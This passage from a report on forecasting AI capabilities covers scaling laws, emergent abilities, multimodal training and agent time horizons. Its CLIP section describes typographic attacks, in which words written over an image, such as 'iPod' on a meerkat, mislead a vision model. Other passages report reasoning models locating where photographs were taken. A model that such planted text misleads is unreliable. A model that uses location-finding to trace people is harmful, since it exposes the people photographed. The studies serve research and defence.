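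The smaller models also formed separate groups when the team measured their loss on the MMLU answers, so right-or-wrong marking did not cause the split. Their loss on the training text, which is the usual measure of training, formed a single smooth cluster. Models with almost the same training loss can therefore still differ in whether they have a particular ability.

The experiment is limited because retraining part of a finished model is not the same as training a new one, and much of what these models learned or failed to learn was an answer format. Larger models also gave more consistent results, so luck may matter mainly near the size where an ability first becomes possible. Nobody outside the companies can check how much luck matters for the largest models. Even so, a forecaster who expects an ability at a certain size should give a probability that the next model will have it, since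 two models with the same design and data could differ.

### What each side has established

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sharp rise in a benchmark score is poor evidence of a sharp change in a model. Most of the claimed jumps in BIG-bench appeared under scoring rules that can make steady progress look sudden. They found such steady progress in GPT-3's arithmetic, the case they could examine most closely. Small models may also be improving even when their scores stay near zero.

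Critics who attribute sudden new abilities to measurement have not shown that all learning is gradual, and later work makes it unlikely that it is. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts their criticism and uses continuous measures of what happens inside the model, but still reports discontinuous changes. Researchers have traced some jumps in Pythia models to specific attention patterns and reproduced most of the effect by inserting those patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, treats it as established that performance on many individual tasks can change abruptly. It adds that a model's behaviour and its internal workings need not change at the same time or equally sharply.

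Almost all the direct evidence of abrupt learning comes from small models and narrow skills. It makes sudden changes in larger models plausible, but we can't infer from it how many of the abilities that surprised forecasters arose abruptly. To find out, researchers would need many saved versions of the largest models, continuous measures of each ability, and ideally several training runs with different seeds. Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't even query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, three of the models behind the original claims, because their developers kept them private.

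## How well can developers predict what their next model will do?

Developers have an advantage over outside forecasters because, before paying for a large training run, they can train much smaller models in the same way and extrapolate from the results. Extrapolation often works well for loss. It is less reliable for benchmark scores, and it is hardest for tasks that all the small models fail.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

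The usual method has two steps. The developer fits a scaling law to the small models and uses it to predict the large model's loss, sometimes measured on the benchmark's own questions. An S-shaped curve, also fitted to existing models, then converts the loss into a score. It can take this form:

score = g + (m − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, g is the score from guessing and m is the highest possible score. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between g and m, and k sets how steeply the score rises.

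Suppose guessing scores 25%, a perfect score is 100%, L₀ is 2.0 and k is 10. A model with a loss of 2.0 then scores 62.5%, and one with a loss of 1.9 scores 80%. A developer who predicts the loss to within 5% can therefore miss the score by more than 17 points. At a loss of 2.6 the score is 25.2%, which is hard to tell from guessing. If all the small models are in that flat region, the developer can't tell from their scores where the curve will rise.

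In the first step, errors often come from badly tuned small models. Developers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each scale, they could see no scaling law. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. Good settings are harder to find for smaller models. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Even perfect tuning would not have helped developers foresee the faster fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026.

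The second step assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that this holds when the training data are the same. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points to models with identical loss that perform very differently on tasks. Fitting the curve is another source of error. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the result can depend on the starting values and settings of the fitting procedure.

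### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known success is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on company code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the prediction was highly accurate.

OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a benchmark of Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It used the pass rate, which is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and found that this relation held approximately:

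−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is the training compute, and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm makes progress visible while pass rates are still low. If each thousandfold increase in compute halved the left-hand side, the pass rate on a typical problem would rise from 1% to 10% with the first increase and to 32% with the second.

OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the group that the report shows in detail and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. However, OpenAI fitted the relation only to problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. The test therefore covered improvement in an ability that small models already had, not the appearance of a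 new one.

The report also describes a trend that reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a set of questions about whether a bet was worth taking, in which the bet's outcome is a distraction. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, so extrapolation would have predicted a low score for GPT-4, but it did well.

### Averages are easier to predict than single tasks

In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), Owen tested the two-step method on many developers' models, which spanned 36 sizes and 11 designs. Owen estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, then fitted curves to the weaker models' scores and compared the predictions with the stronger models' known scores.

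Predictions for models with ten times the compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard, which averages many difficult tasks. For individual BIG-bench tasks, the average error in Owen's paper was 18 points. An average is easier to predict because tasks that improve more than expected offset those that improve less. More than half of the individual tasks had errors below 10%, but a few, especially multiple-choice tasks, had much larger ones.

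The method worked only if models had already made some progress, because scores from poorly performing models gave little idea of when a steep rise would come. Errors also grew as Owen extrapolated further. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about a model's average score and still be surprised by what it can do on a particular task.

### Only a minority of tasks follow a simple trend

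Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores followed a straight line on only 18 of the tasks (39%), after the loss was transformed by a simple formula. On some of the other 28, larger models did worse, or scores rose and then fell. Others had very noisy results or no clear trend, and on some, scores improved suddenly.

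Even the choice of text for measuring loss could change the result. The researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when they measured it on computer code. The details of a test mattered too. Scores on one commonsense test rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, which used a different number of answer options and differed in other details.

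The 39% figure comes from one set of models and counts only tasks that follow a straight line, but a task can be predictable without doing so. A breakthrough can follow an S-shaped curve, for example, though Lourie and colleagues point out that such curves are hard to extrapolate. Better methods may also improve predictions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns how scores develop from the training histories of public models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curves. But it needs scores from earlier in a model's training, so these results don't show that it could predict the performance of a model nobody has begun to train.

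### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict, even though the model only has to pick one of a few options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why. The researchers studied five families of models on twelve benchmarks and followed each question through the calculation that turns probabilities into a score.

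The probability that a model gives to the right answer usually rises steadily with compute. But its score on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers, because a question is marked correct only if the right answer has the highest probability of those listed.

Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 40%. It answers correctly if the other three have 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them has 60%. A better model can even miss a question that a weaker one got right. For example, the probability of the right option might rise from 2% to 10% while that of a plausible wrong option rises from 1% to 12%.

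The team measured how much predictability each step removes. On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When the researchers instead used the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

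A smoother score didn't solve the problem. The Brier score, which had removed apparent jumps in Schaeffer's earlier work, also depends on the wrong options and was not much more predictable than their shares. The errors don't simply cancel out over many questions either, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is competing with the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every option on every question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but those of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude, so it is unclear whether this would work.

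### Fine-tuning smaller models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict abilities that small models do not yet show. They used the fact that a model given extra training on a task begins to succeed at it earlier, at a higher pre-training loss. The more examples the extra training includes, the earlier this happens.

They took saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned each one on different numbers of examples. They described the scores with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

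score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the starting level, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. The team fitted a second formula for how E changes with D, the number of examples: E = k × (log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants. They then reduced D to the few examples a user would put in a prompt, which gave the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

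The team checked the predictions on models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They then removed the best of the small models to see how early the method would still work. It could predict the start of improvement from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on the word problems of GSM8K, and only about 2 times less on the other two benchmarks.

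The team also applied the method to APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost nothing. They predicted that improvement would begin at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, a loss they estimated would require about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 billion to 500 billion. On that scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss could mean misjudging the necessary model size by a factor of two or more. Nobody could check the forecast, because Meta had not built a LLaMA 2 that large. The method also predicts only when improvement will start, not how fast scores will rise afterwards.

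### Trends across public models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used the scores of 77 public models on standard benchmarks instead of training their own models. They found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80% by itself. Within a family of models, these numbers rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, although some families reached higher values than others with the same compute.

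The team then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score on a harder task from the three numbers. They fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested the predictions on 30 models trained with more. They tried four tasks that Wei's team had called emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. With so many models on the chart, the apparent jumps became smooth curves, and the fit to the weaker models often predicted where scores would rise. For the arithmetic tasks, the researchers had to use even weaker models, because many of the original 47 already had nearly perfect scores.

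The same method predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of much weaker models. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The predictions matched the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a similar match on models that existed when the formulas were published.

However, the forecaster needs to know the new model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, or at least how efficiently its model family turns compute into ability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) objects that predictions from compute within one family would be too low, because they miss improvements in method between families. The approach is good at translating scores on easy tests into scores on hard ones, but less good at predicting when a model with those scores will exist.

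### Giving hints on hard problems

A hard benchmark becomes easier if the model sees part of the solution. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used such hints to get useful scores from models that otherwise failed. They showed a model the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token.

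More help raised scores smoothly, much as more compute did. On GSM8K, models in a family called Delphi stayed close to zero until they had used about 10²² operations in training. When they could see half the words of the solution, even models with about a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. The researchers fitted one formula to all the results:

score = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

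C is the logarithm of compute or of model size, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. F is a floor, A and B are the curve's upper and lower limits, and the β terms are fitted constants. To predict the real score of a larger model, the forecaster enters its size and sets H to zero.

The formula used Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of one trained with 10²³. Its prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small Qwen models predicted that a larger one would score almost 100%, but it scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

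The impressive thousandfold extrapolation comes from only one family of models, Delphi, which was the only one of the five that its developers had designed for studying scale. Luck in training also affected the accuracy of the Delphi forecasts. Their average error was 3.3 points with several training runs at most sizes, but 10.2 with only the original runs, mostly one per size. Van Adrichem and colleagues' method also requires a correct worked solution for every problem.

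### Predicting coding agents from their base models

A base model, which has had only pre-training, usually can't work as a coding agent because it doesn't reliably produce the commands that the tools require. It therefore scores close to zero on agent tests, whether or not it would become a good agent after further training. Simpler programming tests are a poor substitute. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten base models and found that those that did better on HumanEval tended, if anything, to become worse agents.

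The team started from runs in which leading AI agents had fixed real software faults. They replayed each run, repeating the software's tests after every change to the code, until they found the change that first made the tests pass. They then gave the base model everything that had happened before that change. They measured the probability the model gave to the successful change, whether it could pick out that change from others that had failed, and whether it could write a working change in 16 attempts.

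All three measures ranked the ten models in nearly the same order as their later scores on SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlations were between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. These rankings help a developer choose which model to train further, but they don't predict the score it will reach. Ten models is a small sample, and some of them differ greatly in size, which makes them easier to rank.

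### An early sign inside the network

Developers can also look for warnings while a model is training. An induction head, which continues repeated patterns, depends on another head that marks each token with the one before it. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether this earlier component could give warning of the induction head.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The alarm came a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training run, before the model learned to continue patterns. Training loss predicted the order in which the models would learn equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead. The forecast ranges were about 300 steps wide and contained the true time for all 15 held-out models. Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on two new set-ups, where it was right for 10 out of 10 models in the first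 and 9 out of 10 in the second.

Two further experiments showed how such an alarm can fail. Howe designed a language in which marking the previous token was useful for other reasons, then trained ten models that could not learn to continue patterns. The alarm went off for all ten. These false alarms stopped when Howe also required an early improvement in behaviour. In the other experiment, halving the learning rate more than doubled the time between the alarm and the ability, so a fixed delay no longer predicted when the ability would appear. A proportional rule did better, with the ability appearing at about 1.19 times the alarm's step count across 80 runs.

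These are small models learning artificial languages, and researchers already knew which component comes before an induction head. They don't know the equivalent component for most abilities that worry people. A company training its largest model also has only one run to observe, and no comparable runs in which the ability never appears, so it can't measure how often it would get a false alarm.

### What a forecaster needs beforehand

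| Method | How far ahead | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | About 2 to 4 times the compute | Training examples of the task |
| Trends across public models (Ruan and colleagues) | From weaker to stronger public models | Many models' scores, some of them above guessing |
| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Up to about 1,000 times the compute, with an error of 3 points | Worked solutions |
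| Decisive steps (Yu and colleagues) | From a base model to the trained agent | Successful runs by other agents, and tests that check them |
| Internal alarm (Howe) | About the last sixth of the wait for the ability | A component known to form earlier |

All of these methods require someone to identify the ability first. A developer who never thinks of testing for an ability will not collect examples of it, write hints for it or look for its precursor.

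Most of the tests also involve models far smaller than today's leading ones. Training the largest Delphi model took about 10²³ operations, a twenty-fifth of what Google used for PaLM in 2022. Companies may have better methods that they don't publish. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various abilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal. Outsiders would need such records to judge how well developers can predict.

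Post-training has made a new model's performance harder to predict. In 2023 a forecast for the base model was often enough, because OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites later research showing that post-training can bring out hidden abilities and make models with similar training compute perform very differently. So a correct prediction of the base model's loss may leave much of the finished model's performance unexplained.

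Developers find it even harder to predict whether a model will solve an unsolved problem, because they have no worked solution to use as a hint and no successful run to replay. OpenAI's researchers could test their unreleased model freely before they gave it the Millennium problems, but its success still surprised them.

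## Does training on images, sound and video make progress harder to predict?

Most of the forecasts described so far concerned text. Today's leading models also learn from images, sound and video, and some forecasters suspect that this is another source of surprises. Such training clearly gives models more kinds of ability, but it is less clear whether it makes each ability harder to predict.

### How one model handles several kinds of data

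Developers can turn every kind of data into one long sequence of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained this way at Meta. One program cut each image into 1,024 pieces and replaced each piece with the nearest entry in a fixed list. Another did the same for speech, using 50 tokens for each second of audio. A single transformer then learned to predict tokens of all kinds.

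Another approach uses a separate network for each kind of data but gives them a shared representation. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI's CLIP, which has one network for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for a picture and its caption similar.

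Both approaches could produce abilities that nobody planned, because what a model learns from one kind of data may help it with another. For example, a model that has read about road signs and architecture might use that knowledge to work out where someone took a photograph. The number of possible tasks also grows. A model that accepts any mixture of text, images, sound and video, and can produce any one of them, has 15 possible mixtures of input and four kinds of output, or 60 combinations, each with many possible tasks. A text-only model has one.

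### Scaling laws for mixed data

Aghajanyan's team did more than 250 training runs with seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, computer code and molecules written as strings of symbols. For any one kind of data, the loss followed a familiar form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, E is the floor on the loss, and the other symbols are fitted constants. These constants differed greatly between types of data. Doubling the number of parameters removed about 23% of the size-related part of the loss for code, but only about 9% for images.

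For a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data, the team added three terms:

L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½[L₁(N, D₁) + L₂(N, D₂)] − C + A′/N^α′ + B′/(D₁ + D₂)^β′

The part in brackets, halved, is the average loss of two separate models. C is the synergy, the most that combining the two kinds of data can reduce the loss. The last two terms are the competition between the two kinds of data for the model's limited capacity and training, which shrinks as the model and its data grow. Suppose C is 0.10 and the competition terms add up to 0.15. The mixed model's loss is then 0.05 higher than the average of the separate models. If a larger model and more data cut the competition to 0.06, the mixed model's loss is 0.04 lower than that average.

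The team used models with at most 6.7 billion parameters to predict that a model trained on both speech and text would begin to outperform separate models at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it beat separate speech and text models. This is one test of one pair of data types, but the team predicted a qualitative change before building the model that showed it.

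Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models on both images and text from the start. Loss scaled as compute to the power −0.049, nearly the same as the −0.048 reported for GPT-3. A law fitted to models with up to 4 billion parameters predicted the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model with an average error of 0.55%. They left open how well this predictability would extend to performance on tasks.

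Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues extended the approach to text, images and sound together in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (October 2026). They fitted a law to 268 runs and used it to predict nine losses in three new runs. Eight predictions were within 2.6%. The exception was the text loss of a model trained first on text alone and then mostly on images and sound. That loss rose sharply and did not settle.

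Their results also show that an average can mislead. Overall, text and images interfered with each other. In a mixture of a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images cancelled the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens. But when the team separated two uses of images, text helped the models understand images and made them worse at generating them. A forecaster who knew only the overall figure would have wrongly predicted that text harms image understanding.

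### Skills that need two kinds of data

Tasks that need both kinds of data give a better reason to expect surprises. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, gave small networks four pictures of digits and four recordings of spoken digits, and asked for four digits as answers. The networks could get the first answer from the pictures, the second from the recordings and the third from either. The fourth was the last digit of the sum of a pictured number and a spoken one, so knowing only one of them didn't help.

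The researchers fixed the total amount of data and varied how many pictures came with a matching recording. On the fourth digit, the networks did no better than guessing until they had about 2,900 different pairs and had seen pairs about 40,000 times, counting repeats. Unpaired pictures and recordings never helped with that digit. The networks learned the other three digits without this delay. The researchers measured loss, so a pass-or-fail cutoff in the scoring can't explain the threshold.

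In another experiment, a model with 210 million parameters had to judge whether a sentence about two photographs was true. The number of pairs it needed to do better than guessing varied with the random seed, and some runs never did better. The median was about 2,550 pairs, but the fitted spread implies that about a sixth of runs would need more than 6,500.

This is the best evidence that multimodal training can itself make an ability appear late and abruptly. The thresholds are tiny, however, compared with the 400 million pairs of images and text that OpenAI collected for CLIP. Large models probably pass them early for common combinations of data, so they would matter mainly for rare ones. A third experiment, on questions about images, also showed no threshold, in a task where much of the answer could be guessed from the wording of the question.

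A larger model shows a similar order of events. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, a 2025 paper, tracks BAGEL, a model that both interprets and produces images. The table gives the amount of training BAGEL needed to reach 85% of its best score on each kind of task.

| Task | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Understanding images | 0.18 trillion |
| Generating images | 0.68 trillion |
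| Simple image editing | 2.64 trillion |
| Image editing that requires reasoning | 3.61 trillion |

Editing requires both understanding and generation, so it makes sense that editing came later. The score on the hardest task tripled from 15 to 45 late in training, without a clear sign in the loss. But the developers had raised the image resolution and changed the data mixture after about 2.5 trillion tokens, which may account for part of the gain.

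### CLIP and written words

CLIP was trained to match images with their texts in batches of 32,768 pairs. Users could then classify pictures by giving it the names of possible categories. Radford and colleagues found that it had also learned, to varying degrees, to read text in images, recognise places and identify actions in videos. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Radford with having "first observed that CLIP was learning to read", which suggests that its developers had not set out to teach it to read.

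Being able to read gave CLIP an odd weakness. OpenAI found a unit inside CLIP that responded both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", and used those characters to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. In another example from the *Multimodal Neurons* article, someone wrote "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. A classifier that couldn't read would not make this mistake, so the weakness came from combining images with text.

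Researchers have since found particular attention heads that make a model vulnerable to misleading text in images. *Dyslexify* (2025) reports that switching these heads off improves accuracy on such images by up to 22% and lowers it on ordinary images by less than 1%. Other models have the same weakness. *SCAM* (2025) reports that misleading words in photographs cut the accuracy of vision-language models by 26 percentage points on average, with no noticeable link to model size. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) uses printed stickers to examine the problem in household robots.

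CLIP's average error on 39 tests was much easier to predict than its results on individual tests. The average followed a smooth trend over a 44-fold range of compute, while the individual results were much noisier. Owen later found the same pattern in language models.

### A video model that solves mazes

Google DeepMind's Veo 3 generates short videos from a picture and an instruction. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on tasks it had not been trained to do, such as outlining objects or moving a red circle through a maze without crossing the walls. They analysed 18,384 videos from an informal survey of 62 tasks and seven tests with measured results.

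Veo 3 solved 78% of 5×5 mazes when given ten attempts at each. Veo 2, announced about five months earlier, solved 14%. If every attempt at every maze had the same chance of success, Veo 3 would succeed on about 14% of attempts and Veo 2 on about 1.5%. Someone who had given Veo 2 only one attempt at each maze would therefore have seen almost no sign of the ability.

Veo 3's other results were uneven. It scored 0.77 at detecting edges, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised software, and did worse than chance on visual analogies that involved rotation or reflection. On symmetry puzzles, changing the wording of the instruction moved its score by up to 40 points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns. A language model rewrites users' instructions before Veo receives them, and that model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. To check whether the same was true of the mazes, Wiedemer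 and colleagues gave the pictures to a language model alone, which could not solve them reliably.

The researchers who tested Veo expect video models to become general tools for vision, as language models did for text, but results from 2026 are a reason for caution. *How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) reports that leading models, including Seedance 2.0, succeeded on fewer than 25% of generation tasks that required logic and on about 0% of interactive ones. Han, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ViGoR-Bench*, found significant reasoning deficits in more than 20 leading visual generators. These benchmarks differ from the Veo tests, so the results don't contradict each other, but anyone who extrapolated from Veo's results on mazes to visual reasoning in general would have been too optimistic.

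World models, which learn from video how scenes change, also show how much the data matter. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026), increasing a model from 170 million to 1 billion parameters raised its score for marking out regions of an image from 0.522 to 0.610 when it learned from the BigVideo collection. With BabyView, a collection of footage from young children's point of view, the same increase raised the score only from 0.496 to 0.500.

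Leading models also differ widely in how well they interpret images. *AdaLoop* (2026) compares them on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws, folding and counting points.

| Model | Standard puzzles | Puzzles outside the standard range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3% | 48.7% |

Two other models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Grok 4.6, scored only about 30% on the standard puzzles. Ruan and colleagues could summarise a language model's benchmark scores with three numbers, but a forecaster would probably need a separate measure of visual skill.

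### Locating photographs

In 2021 OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise when one of their own photographs was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood. Models that reason at length have since become much better at this. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models with 268 people who had little experience of the task, using 500 photographs, mostly from California. California law treats a location as sensitive if it is accurate to within 564 metres. The reasoning models' first guesses were that accurate for an average of 11.6% of photographs, about twice the human rate.

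Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, tested models on 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, after removing famous landmarks and other obvious giveaways. The models had to list visual clues, then narrow down the location from region to street. Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7% of the photographs within 1 kilometre and 58.5% within 25 kilometres, at a cost of about 17 cents each. The two studies used different photographs and distances, so the gap between their results doesn't measure a year's progress.

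Shi and colleagues also found that climate, vegetation and terrain mostly reveal the region, while precise guesses depend on small local details. When they altered those details, the share of guesses within 1 kilometre fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. The ability combines recognising details with knowing where they occur, and no developer had to train a model specifically for it. It was still partly foreseeable, because researchers had already built specialised programs for locating photographs, and Radford and colleagues had listed the skill among CLIP's abilities. But now anyone with access to a general model could locate photographs cheaply.

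### The largest misses were in text

Training on images, sound and video is probably not the main source of surprise, because the worst forecasts have not been about vision or sound. The largest misses of 2025 and 2026 were in mathematics, and progress in competitive programming also came much sooner than expected. Both fields need little beyond text. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, the forecasters also missed on the two text benchmarks, while the image and video results both fell inside their intervals.

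One exception is that AI Digest's participants underestimated the 2025 score on OSWorld, where agents often work from screenshots, though they missed by more on the text-based hacking benchmark Cybench.

Some physical abilities have come later than expected. Researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted that AI would be able to fold laundry by 2023, but it could not. Veo 3 also failed when Wiedemer and colleagues asked it to show how to do this. Even a convincing video would not show that a robot could do the task, because a robot also has to control its grip and recover from mistakes.

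Forecasters have asked far fewer questions about vision and robots than about text, so these comparisons are weak. A proper test would be to train pairs of models with the same compute, one on text alone and one on mixed data, and record forecasts of their task scores beforehand. If the forecasts were less accurate for the mixed-data models on the same tasks, that would show multimodal training had made those abilities harder to predict. None of the studies here did this; they measured loss or described abilities that had already appeared. The evidence so far supports only the weaker claim that multimodal training adds to the range of abilities forecasters have to predict.

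## What do agents, tools and longer thinking add?

The third suspected source of surprise is the use of models as agents. An agent works through many steps, so a small change in how often it gets a step right can greatly change how much it finishes. Developers can also improve a model after pre-training by giving it tools, better instructions or more time to think. A forecast based only on the size of the training run omits these gains.

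### Why small gains in reliability matter

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the whole task. The chance of completing n steps is then sⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the number of steps that an agent completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln s

| Chance that each step succeeds | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
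|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |

When an agent's success rate on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, its score on a test of single steps rises by only 0.9 percentage points, but it can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same overall chance of success.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to show that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Doubling the task length from 64 steps to 128 requires raising s from about 0.989 to 0.995, and the next doubling needs only half as large a gain. Task length can therefore grow exponentially while progress on single steps seems to be slowing.

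### When one error leads to another

The formula assumes that s stays constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning to test how real models behave. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting 15 turns in a row right. At a constant rate, that would mean an accuracy of about 95% per turn, which is well below its accuracy on the first turn, so its accuracy was falling as the task went on.

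To find out why, the researchers varied the number of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more it contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfectly accurate when the record had no errors, but they too did worse when it had some. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models learn during pre-training to continue a text in the same manner, mistakes included. The formula is too optimistic for such models, because one error makes the next more likely.

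Agents can complete longer tasks if they can correct their own errors. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error. The agent then has a 50% chance of completing about 693 steps, up from 69 without repairs, which is the same gain it would get from making a tenth as many errors.

There is some evidence that agents have become less likely to repeat actions that don't work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) examined failed attempts by two OpenAI models. A version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1, an early reasoning model, did so in 2 of 32. o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 cases compared with 8, but the tasks it failed were also harder.

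### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa's team at METR measured each task by the time it takes a person, not by the number of steps. Their 170 tasks came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a script from four file names, takes three seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow person. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, with automatic scoring. For each agent, the team fitted this curve:

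chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h when β is 1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025.

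The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes people, and agents usually work several times faster. An agent with that horizon has about even odds across two-hour tasks as a whole, but its odds vary widely from task to task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

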